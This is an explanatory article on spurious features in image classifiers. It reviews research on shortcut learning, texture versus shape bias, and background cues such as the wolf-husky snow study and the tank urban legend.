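# Spurious and low-level features in image classifiers, and when an unexpected label is wrong

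## What does an image classifier learn from, and what is a spurious feature?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. Developers adjust the program until its answers match the labels on a collection of pictures, rather than writing rules for telling a dog from a cat. The program learns to use whatever in those pictures predicts the label, which may be the animal's outline, the pattern of its fur, the lawn behind it, or a regularity in the pixel values that people would miss. A classifier can therefore do very well on its test and still give a photograph a label that no person would expect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that seem to recognise cows well until the cow stands on a beach, because the networks had learned to use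 grass as a predictor of "cow".

The problem has several names, among them shortcut learning, dataset bias and "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans had learned to read the faces of the people questioning him, and he failed when he could not see them. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, trace the term from animal psychology to machine learning. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the behaviour as still common across machine-learning benchmarks, where high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on particular subgroups.

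### Training and testing on one distribution

An image classifier learns from images that each have one label. It computes a probability for every label from an image's pixels, using a large number of adjustable values called weights. A formula called the loss turns these probabilities into a penalty, usually −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. The penalty is 0.01 for p = 0.99, 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. The training algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times.

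The formula depends only on the probability of the correct label, not on how the classifier arrived at it. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that the optimisation does not account for attributes such as the background, so if one of them follows the label closely and is easier to learn, the classifier will come to rely on it.

A low penalty on the training images could also come from memorising them. Developers therefore split their collection at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other, the test set. After a random split, both parts come from the same distribution, with the same cameras, places and breeds in roughly the same proportions. Test accuracy is a sound check against memorising but a very weak check on what the classifier has learned, because a regularity that runs through the whole collection helps on the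 test set just as it did in training.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are enough to classify both the training set and the test set correctly: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. The network had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in other positions. Nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the right choice, though people would have used it. Bell and Wang (2024) make the general point in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the training algorithm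 finds.

A network's design somewhat limits which features it can use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used location in the star-and-moon problem, because it slides small filters across the whole image, and each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a dark spot, wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these responses. Khurshudov (2015) explains in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…* why spots can be enough to identify a leopard. A leopard's outline changes with every pose, but its spots are visible in nearly every picture, so a network can lower its error by detecting spots and ignoring how the body fits together. He tested a pretrained network on a picture of a leopard-print sofa, which gave the essay its title.

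A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and, at each layer, updates its description of each patch with information from all the others, so distant parts of the picture can interact from the first layer. Ye and colleagues describe transformers as more flexible than convolutional networks but needing more data. Vision-language models such as CLIP use captions as labels. CLIP's developers trained an image network and a text network together on captioned pictures until a picture and its own caption produced similar lists of numbers. To classify an image with CLIP, a user writes out the candidate labels and picks the one whose numbers are closest to the image's. Anything in a picture that helps predict its caption can still lower the loss during training.

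### On the object, beside it, or in the file

A *cue* is a property of the picture, such as outline, fur texture, colour or background. A *feature* is a quantity that the classifier computes from the pixels and uses in its decision. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) counts any function from images to numbers as a feature, including one that measures how "furry" an image is. A feature need not match a cue exactly. For example, a classifier may detect a lawn through a feature that measures how green the lower half of the image is.

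A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what people mean by the label. A *shortcut* is a decision rule based on spurious features. It works on the usual test set but fails when the correlation between those features and the label changes.

Texture is a surface pattern whose local statistics are roughly the same across a region. The texture of fur is part of the animal and can be good evidence for its label. Khurshudov points out that a jaguar has large rosettes with a small black spot inside, a leopard has smaller rosettes, and a cheetah has plain spots. Texture causes trouble when a network relies on it and ignores everything else, as when a network classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

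A lawn in the background may predict the label "dog" quite reliably, both in the test set and outside it, but it doesn't determine whether the animal is a dog, since a cat can also be on a lawn.

An image's *low-level statistics* are regularities in its pixel values, such as frequency content, noise or compression traces, that a program can compute without recognising any object. Compression traces come from how the picture was made or stored. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) documents how detectors trained to separate photographs from AI-generated images learned from these traces. In GenImage, a common training collection for such detectors, the generated images are uncompressed while the photographs are JPEG files, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail. When the researchers compressed the generated images, the detectors became much more likely to call them natural. Compression might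 have removed marks left by the generator, so the researchers also compressed real photographs of faces, which have no such marks. The detectors recognised these as natural more often the harder they were compressed, so they were relying partly on JPEG compression.

General-purpose networks carry this kind of information too. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 of them, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and versions of CLIP. A simple linear classifier could use the outputs of many of these networks to predict, well above chance, how strongly an image was compressed or sharpened and which make of camera took it.

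Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in gathering the data. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do. A photographer's signature that is on all the waterbird pictures and no others is an accident of collection, as is the compression gap in GenImage. Both kinds of correlation are spurious if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics. But if the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

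Researchers disagree on what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal and comes from chance or a third variable. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject, and only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. Far more treated a correlation as spurious because it does not hold on new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is not what a person would use (18%); some papers fell under several of these. The choice of definition matters for a feature such as fur texture, which is relevant to an animal's species and mostly holds up on new photographs. It is not spurious by those two criteria, but a classifier that relies mainly on fur does not identify animals the way people do.

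Spurious features cause visible failures under *distribution shift*, a difference between the training images and the images that the classifier later receives. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) divides an image into core and spurious features. It defines the relevant kind of shift as one where, among images with a given label, the core features have the same distribution in training and in use, but the distribution of the spurious features changes. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, illustrate this with fur colour. In their example, the training set contains only bright dogs and dark cats, so colour predicts species perfectly, but colour and species are independent in the images that the classifier later receives.

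### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that dogs and cats are equally common and that a classifier has three cues available, each pointing to either dog or cat. The figures here are invented. In the training pictures, fur texture alone gives the right answer 97% of the time and shape alone 90%. Background alone gives it 80% of the time, because most of the dogs are on lawns and most of the cats are indoors. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the class, so among dogs, for example, having typical dog fur is unrelated to being on a lawn.

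Under these assumptions, the best rule adds up log-odds. A cue that is right with probability q gets the weight ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 3.48 for texture, 2.20 for shape and 1.39 for background. The rule adds the weight if the cue points to dog and subtracts it if the cue points to cat. The label is "dog" if the sum s is positive, and the probability of dog is 1/(1 + e^−s).

The combined weight of shape and background is slightly greater than that of texture (3.58 against 3.48), so the rule follows texture unless both of the other cues contradict it. It is right when texture and at least one other cue are right (0.97 × 0.98 = 0.951), and when texture is wrong but both others are right (0.03 × 0.72 = 0.022). Its accuracy is therefore 97.2%, the highest possible with these three cues, compared with 97% for texture alone.

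Now take a cat with a curly coat, of a kind that in the training pictures belonged almost entirely to dogs.

| Picture | Texture | Shape | Background | Sum | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curly-coated cat on a lawn | +3.48 | −2.20 | +1.39 | +2.67 | 0.935 |
| The same cat indoors | +3.48 | −2.20 | −1.39 | −0.11 | 0.47 |

The classifier labels the cat a dog, with a probability of 0.935, when it is on the lawn, and identifies the same animal as a cat, just barely, when it is indoors. The 0.935 matches the training data, in which 93.5% of the pictures with this combination of cues show dogs. This is one reason why deciding whether the label is an error takes some care. The problem would also be hard to notice in testing, because only 3% of cats have dog-like fur and 20% of those are on lawns, so a test with 1,000 cats would include about six with dog-like fur on a lawn.

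Now suppose that a groomer has shorn every animal and texture indicates dog or cat at random, while the weights are unchanged from training. The rule is right 98% of the time when texture happens to be right and 72% of the time when it is wrong. Each case occurs half the time, so overall accuracy is 85%, while shape alone would still score 90%. Adding texture to shape raised accuracy by seven points on the usual test, but lowers it by five points here.

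Nothing in the loss refers to the cues that people use. Texture got the largest weight because it was the most predictive cue in the training pictures, and no other criterion was in play. Ilyas and colleagues make the same observation about tails and ears, which are no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts the label equally well. (A real network does not have three tidy cues to add up, and it need not arrive at the best rule.)

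Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, sorted a public collection of dog and cat photographs by hand into bright and dark animals, leaving out ambiguous ones such as dalmatians. They then trained on bright dogs and dark cats and tested on dark dogs and bright cats. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, repeated the set-up with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained from scratch. It scored 95.0% on the training pictures and 40.3% on the reversed colours. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so colour was leading the network to wrong answers.

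Kim and colleagues had used the same type of network but started from one already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network scored 75.0% on the reversed colours and 92.5% on the ordinary test set, which mixes colours freely. The true labels of that set were not public, so the 92.5% is agreement with a second network trained on the full collection. They credit the earlier training for the better result, which is plausible, though the two experiments may differ in other ways. Both experiments are also more extreme than ordinary life, because the planted correlation had no exceptions. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) again plants a fur-colour correlation in a cat-and-dog task, this time using a vision-language model to sort the animals.

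*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) shows that the feature a classifier learns may only loosely match the cue planted in its training data. In one variant, all the cats in the training set had light fur, and a search for confident mistakes found dogs labelled as cats. Many of these dogs had light fur, but others were standing in front of a light background. The classifier had apparently learned something closer to light pixels than to light fur.

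## Do image classifiers recognise objects by texture or by shape?

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its fur and its outline, so a high test score does not show which of the two a classifier uses. Researchers have used two kinds of test to separate texture from shape. In a *cue-conflict* test, they combine the texture of one object with the shape of another and record which label the classifier gives. In a *cue-suppression* test, they damage one cue in ordinary pictures and measure how far accuracy falls. The best-known cue-conflict experiment suggested that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture, while a large cue-suppression experiment in 2025 suggested that they rely on shape. The two tests measure different things, so these results conflict less than they appear to.

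"Shape" also has two meanings here. *Global shape* is the overall arrangement of an object's parts, such as the relative positions of a bear's head, back and legs. *Local shape* is the contour of a small part, such as a claw or an ear.

### Sofas, patches and glass animals

Khurshudov's leopard-print sofa was an informal cue-conflict picture. CaffeNet, a pretrained network, failed on it, and so did every commercial recognition service he tried once he had turned the sofa by 90 degrees. He guessed that ImageNet contained too few such sofas for a network to learn to use more than the spots, and that adding more would help. But he tested only one sofa, so his result doesn't show how common the problem was.

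Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how many ImageNet pictures a network could classify correctly from small patches alone. They modified ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to process each patch of a picture separately. The resulting BagNet computes the evidence for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels from every patch, averages it over the patches, and turns the averages into probabilities. The average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so a BagNet cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts, and a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

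Using patches of 17 by 17 pixels from pictures 224 pixels wide, the BagNet ranked the correct label among its five most probable for 80.5% of the test pictures. This "top-five" accuracy matches that of AlexNet, the convolutional network that started the field's turn to deep learning in 2012. The BagNet's accuracy rose to 87.6% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture's area.

A classifier can therefore label most ImageNet images correctly without using global shape. The patches may still contribute shape as well as texture, since many of the most useful ones showed small shapes such as eyes, legs, a flamingo's beak or typewriter keys. For the tench, a large fish, the useful patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up.

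Ordinary networks don't necessarily work like BagNets. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on pictures that an algorithm had scrambled into textures. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found many of the pictures very hard to recognise. Distant parts of a picture had little joint effect on VGG-16's output, but a larger one on the output of deeper and more accurate networks.

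Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on objects that people recognise easily by shape. Neither network's first label was correct for any of the photographs of 20 glass figurines. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass otter "oxygen mask". Both networks also failed on all 40 outline drawings. "Envelope" was among VGG-19's first five labels for 19 of the drawings, probably because envelopes are also white with thin dark lines.

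The networks did better on solid black silhouettes. VGG-19 had the correct label among its first five for 20 out of 40, so it was using some information from the contour. It got only seven right by the same measure when the silhouettes were white on black, and nine when they were red on white, where the labels for a cannon included "fire engine".

Baker and colleagues then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and rearranged their parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the small curves. The correct label stayed among the network's top five guesses for five of the six pictures, while ten students who saw each picture for one second could name only 23% of them. When the researchers kept the global shape but made the edges jagged, the network failed and people had no difficulty. Six pictures is a small sample, and rearranging the parts cut the network's average probability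 for the correct label by more than half, but the two results together are good evidence that VGG-19 used local shape much more than global shape.

They also filled 40 silhouettes with the textures of other objects. VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's label in 23 cases and a lower one in 17. The shape's label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals. One explanation they suggest is that a manufactured object such as a sofa can have almost any pattern, so texture is a poor guide to its label. Most of the network's first choices matched neither object, so the experiment provides fairly little evidence about whether the network prefers texture or shape.

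### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared the roles of texture and shape systematically. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, elephant and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. These were typically patches of skin or fur for animals, and often many copies side by side for manufactured objects, such as a mass of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

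They combined the two sets with *style transfer*, an algorithm that changes an image's pixels until a pretrained network's response at each position resembles its response to the object photograph, which preserves the layout. The overall statistics of the responses also have to resemble those for the texture picture. These statistics are the sums G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p)F_j(p), where F_i(p) is the response of filter i at position p. Each sum measures how strongly two filters respond together across the whole picture, but not where. The researchers made 1,280 cue-conflict pictures this way, including the cat with elephant skin.

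The study tested 97 people across nine experiments. In each trial, an observer saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then a noise pattern, which limits further processing in the brain and makes the comparison with a one-pass network fairer. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither texture nor shape. The networks received the same pictures, and the researchers grouped the networks' 1,000 possible labels into the same 16 categories.

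*Shape bias* is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks were below 50%, which means they had a *texture bias*.

The shape-bias formula leaves out the many answers that match neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report results for a ResNet-50 of their own on nearly the same pictures. It gave the shape's label for 11.7% of them and the texture's label for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 19.5%, but about 40% of its answers matched neither.

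### Training on pictures without useful texture

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks relied on texture because texture predicts the labels in ImageNet. To test this, they made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer gives each photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting. A tabby cat may have the brushwork of a seascape, so texture no longer predicts the label, but the overall shape mostly survives.

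Tests with BagNets confirmed that the change had worked. A BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-five accuracy when the researchers trained and tested it on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when they used Stylized-ImageNet for both. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ImageNet. It also reached 82.6% top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs, although it had never trained on them. The ImageNet-trained network scored only 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet.

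This lowered "top-one" accuracy, the share of ordinary ImageNet pictures for which the network's first choice was right, from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both collections brought it back to 74.6%, and further training on ImageNet alone raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the original. Using this last network instead of the original as the starting point for a program that finds and outlines objects raised the program's score on a common test from 70.7 to 75.1.

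The network trained only on stylised pictures was more accurate than the ordinary one under almost every distortion the researchers tried, including noise and reduced contrast, but not under blur. Shape may not explain this robustness, because stylising the pictures also exposes the network to far more varied surfaces. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite later work in which stylised training pictures improved robustness independently of shape bias.

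### Objections to the conflict pictures

Burgert and colleagues make three objections to the experiment. First, the texture pictures also contain colours and pieces of contour, so a network that labels a boat covered in chair texture as "chair" may be responding to parts of a chair. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. Because a convolutional network adds up local evidence from the whole picture, this favours the texture's label even if the network has no preference for texture. Third, the human observers chose among icons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape when they were unsure.

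The third objection could explain part of the humans' 95.9% preference for shape, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it. The first two are more serious for the networks' scores, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the first in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They found that the networks' accuracy on the shape labels of the conflict pictures correlated with their accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the "shape" in these pictures is largely local.

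They also asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in such pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between participants was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. So in many of the pictures, people may have chosen the shape because they could not identify the texture.

Kim and colleagues also object to the shape-bias formula. A network that gives the shape's label for 8% of the pictures and the texture's label for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gives them for 80% and 20%. A rising score can therefore mean that the network has become better at using shape, or just worse at using texture.

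### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time instead of putting shape and texture in conflict. They took 50 photographs for each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each photograph. To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. To disrupt local shape, they shuffled a 6 × 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

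Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of a given photograph, again for 200 milliseconds. They chose from written category names rather than icons, and could also answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the 12 networks retained.

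| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional network) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
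| MobileNetV3 (small convolutional network) | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (vision transformer trained on captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, and almost three quarters when the 6 × 6 shuffle disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. In a separate analysis, 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet labels depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall.

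Their strongest argument is that a 37-pixel square still contains nearly all of its original texture, so shuffling the squares should have hurt ResNet-50's performance much less if the network simply added up patches of fur and skin. The 28% that the network retains depends somewhat on the 0.5 threshold. It rises to 36% if the most probable category counts as the network's answer, but the ranking of the cues stays the same.

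The first column is harder to interpret. People certainly use global shape, yet they retained 96.5% of their accuracy when the researchers shuffled nine squares, each 75 pixels wide. Evidently a square of that size often contains enough of the object to identify it. A small drop in accuracy on this test therefore does not show that a person or a network ignores global shape.

The columns are also hard to compare because the methods did not suppress each cue equally. By the researchers' measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail (0.55 on one measure and 0.49 on another), while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape on their combined measure. They acknowledge that suppression leaves some of each cue behind and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the squares.

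Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to measure the damage from different alterations on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, without using any of the networks under test, and computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is 1 − J_altered/J_clean, so if blurring reduced J from 4 to 1, the index would be 0.75. They then compared blurred pictures with pictures warped by a smooth grid distortion, at equal values of the index.

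When blur and warping damaged the images equally, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks depend more on texture than on shape, whereas Burgert and colleagues concluded the opposite.

This is a fair correction to the method, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Jiang and colleagues changed the operations as well as the scale. They used warping instead of shuffling, and ordinary Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter. Gaussian blur also weakens contours, and Burgert and colleagues had found that it preserved less shape than the filter they chose (0.66 against 0.80), so some of the loss from blur may be a loss of shape. Jiang and colleagues also accept that the index depends on which hand-designed measurements go into it.

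### Preferring a cue and depending on it

Even with perfect pictures, a conflict test and a suppression test could give different answers for the same classifier. For example, the invented dog-and-cat classifier gave texture more weight than shape (3.48 against 2.20). When texture and shape disagree and the background is neutral, it always chooses the label that matches the texture, so its shape bias is 0%.

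Removing texture from the ordinary pictures drops its term from the sum. The classifier then follows shape, which outweighs background, and its accuracy falls from 97.2% to 90%, which is 93% of the original. The classifier always follows texture when the cues disagree, but it hardly depends on texture because it can use shape instead.

The real results for ResNet-50 can be consistent in the same way. The network followed texture in 78% of the decisions that matched either texture or shape, and an ordinary ResNet-50 retained 80% of its accuracy when a filter reduced texture. The first figure is relevant to odd objects such as leopard-print sofas, while the second is more relevant to smooth or slightly blurred photographs of normal objects.

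Each test also has limits. A network that labels conflict pictures by texture may still have information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, and it identified the shape in 66% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 81%, where guessing would give 6%. The shape information was present but had less influence than texture on the final label. In a suppression test, a small loss of performance may mean that the network never used the cue or that another cue replaced it. A large loss may come from dependence on the cue, heavier damage to the image, or artefacts that were absent from the training images.

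In the ICML position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that texture dominates on both tests once the pictures are clean enough. Kayyam objects to the textured backgrounds in the conflict pictures and to the cues that remain in the suppressed ones. The paper instead uses very simple pictures, 28 pixels wide, in which every square is striped and every circle is dotted. The shapes vary randomly in size and position. Either shape or texture is enough to solve the training task, so the network can use whichever it learns first.

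After training on 5,000 such pictures, the networks were almost perfect on new pictures of the same kind. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed, because the networks followed texture and ignored shape. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so here they both preferred texture and depended on it more. In the texture-only pictures, texture filled the whole frame, leaving no trace of the outline. Kayyam reports the same pattern on textured versions of two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

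The design deals with residual cues better than filtering photographs does. But the outcome probably depends on how visible the stripes and dots are compared with the outlines, and a 28-pixel square has room for little outline. The design shows that small networks readily rely on texture when texture and shape both work as cues, but it cannot show how much a network trained on a million photographs depends on texture.

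The disagreement over shape is also narrower than the papers' titles suggest. The abstract of the position paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes most evidence of shape bias to local fragments of contour. Burgert and colleagues also emphasise local shape, and Baker and colleagues reached a similar view in 2018. None of them found that ordinary convolutional networks rely on global shape as people do.

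### Architecture, augmentation or training recipe?

Kayyam attributes texture bias to the small filters of convolutional networks and to their pooling layers, which merge neighbouring responses and discard the exact positions that define global shape. Kayyam argues that more varied training data changes the network's answers but not the underlying mechanism, so the bias returns when the pictures change again. The proposed remedy is a new architecture, such as a network with feedback connections or explicit representations of parts and wholes.

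Hermann and colleagues attribute the preference for texture mostly to the training data. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, using either the shapes or the textures as labels. In one set, each picture showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so their design does not prevent them from classifying by shape.

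They then traced part of the texture bias to random cropping, a routine step in ordinary ImageNet training. Developers cut a random piece out of each training picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it so that the network sees more variety. Such a piece often shows an animal's fur but only part of its outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, though top-one accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

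Other forms of *augmentation*, meaning random changes to the training pictures, raised shape bias instead. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise alongside random crops raised it to 36.1%. Keeping at least 64% of the picture in each crop brought it to 48.7%, and applying the changes more often and training for longer brought it to 62.2%. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on hand-drawn sketches but fell to 71.1% on ordinary ImageNet.

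The architecture and the training task had smaller effects. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with a form of attention, the operation used in transformers, left shape bias about the same (20.2% against 23.2%). A network trained on unlabelled pictures with the SimCLR method reached 37.0%, but one trained on labelled pictures with the same augmentation reached 40.4%, so the augmentation seems to have mattered more than the task.

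The two ResNet-50s in the suppression experiment support this side of the argument. They have the same architecture, but the modern training recipe raised retained accuracy without local shape from 28% to 62%. But modern recipes include augmentations that resemble the suppression itself. One blanks out squares of the picture, and a network trained that way may simply cope better with shuffled squares. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also still depended heavily on local shape despite more up-to-date training, so the recipe is not the whole explanation.

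Kayyam's own comparison gives only limited support to the claim about convolution. A plain network with no convolutions and no built-in information about which pixels are close together also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, and so did a vision transformer. This suggests that the images, or a general tendency for networks to learn easy features first, contributed to the result. A "sparse" convolutional network, which limits how many units are active at once, shifted towards shape without any change to the data. But the gain did not carry over to the digits and clothing, so it is fairly weak evidence that changing the architecture can fix the problem.

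How well a training recipe works also depends on the test. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 on the older conflict pictures and on a new benchmark with separate pictures for each cue. On the old pictures, adversarial training, which uses slightly perturbed images, appeared to increase shape preference strongly, while SimCLR-type training had no significant effect. On the new benchmark, the results were reversed. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference.

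The new benchmark measures shape on objects such as clocks and hourglasses, and texture on others such as strawberries and brain coral. The researchers selected each object because one of these cues identifies it well, so the balance between the two scores depends partly on which objects they chose.

Current evidence favours data and training over architecture as the main influence on how often a network follows texture. ResNet-50's shape choices rose from 22% to 81% when only the training pictures changed, which is hard to explain if the architecture fixes the bias. Kayyam may still be right about global shape. A network can score higher on the conflict pictures by using local contours more, and neither augmentation nor a modern training recipe has clearly made a convolutional network recognise the arrangement of a whole object.

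### Vision-language models

CLIP came closest to people in the suppression experiment. It retained 75.8% of its accuracy without local shape, compared with 76.3% for people, and its other three results were within about three percentage points of theirs. Burgert and colleagues suggest that training on captions makes a network rely more on a picture's meaning and less on its surface detail. They also cite 2025 work by Gavrikov and colleagues as evidence that vision-language models use shape more like people do.

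Kim and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, by training a linear classifier on each model's image network. All three had a statistically significant preference for shape on the new benchmark, but only one did on the older conflict pictures.

Jiang and colleagues found that a CLIP transformer retained 85% of its accuracy under blur and 86% under warping, compared with 73% and 78% for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Captions may not explain the difference, because CLIP also trained on far more pictures. DeiT3, a transformer trained without captions, retained 93% under blur and 85% under warping, so a network can resist both kinds of damage without learning from language. These results are for image classifiers and may not apply to chat systems that answer questions about an image.

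## How far does the background decide the label?

Unlike texture and shape, the background is not part of the object. In most controlled tests, a misleading background lowers accuracy by between 5 and 25 percentage points, so most labels stay the same. The drop varies widely between categories, and some lose more than 50 points. The best-known stories about backgrounds are weaker evidence than these tests.

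### Tanks, wolves and horses

The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the most famous story about a classifier that learned the background, and finds no original source for any of them. In one version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. It worked perfectly on the original pictures but failed on new ones, because all the tank pictures came from cloudy days and the network had learned to detect the weather. The versions disagree about the decade, the country, the type of photograph, and whether the network had learned clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed.

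The essay traces the story to a talk in the early 1960s. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a speaker describe a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it only told bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. The talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a simple network to detect tanks in aerial photographs. They reported no such failure in their 1964 paper, and their method may have removed differences in overall brightness. People who retold the story seem to have turned someone's reasonable question into a fact.

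In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow. People who retell the story often leave out that the researchers did this on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple linear classifier on the output of an early layer of a pretrained network. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

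To test whether people would notice the classifier's reliance on snow, the researchers showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that covers parts of a picture to estimate which parts matter for the label. Only three then trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment is evidence that explanations help people find a planted shortcut, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one.

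*LIMEtree* (2020) casts doubt on the importance of snow in the best-known husky picture. LIME covers a patch of snow with the patch's average colour, which is off-white and still looks like snow. This criticism of LIME is fair, but the snow rule does not depend on LIME alone, because it also described the classifier's answers on the 60 further pictures. *LIMEtree* also evidently used a different classifier, since its network could answer "chihuahua".

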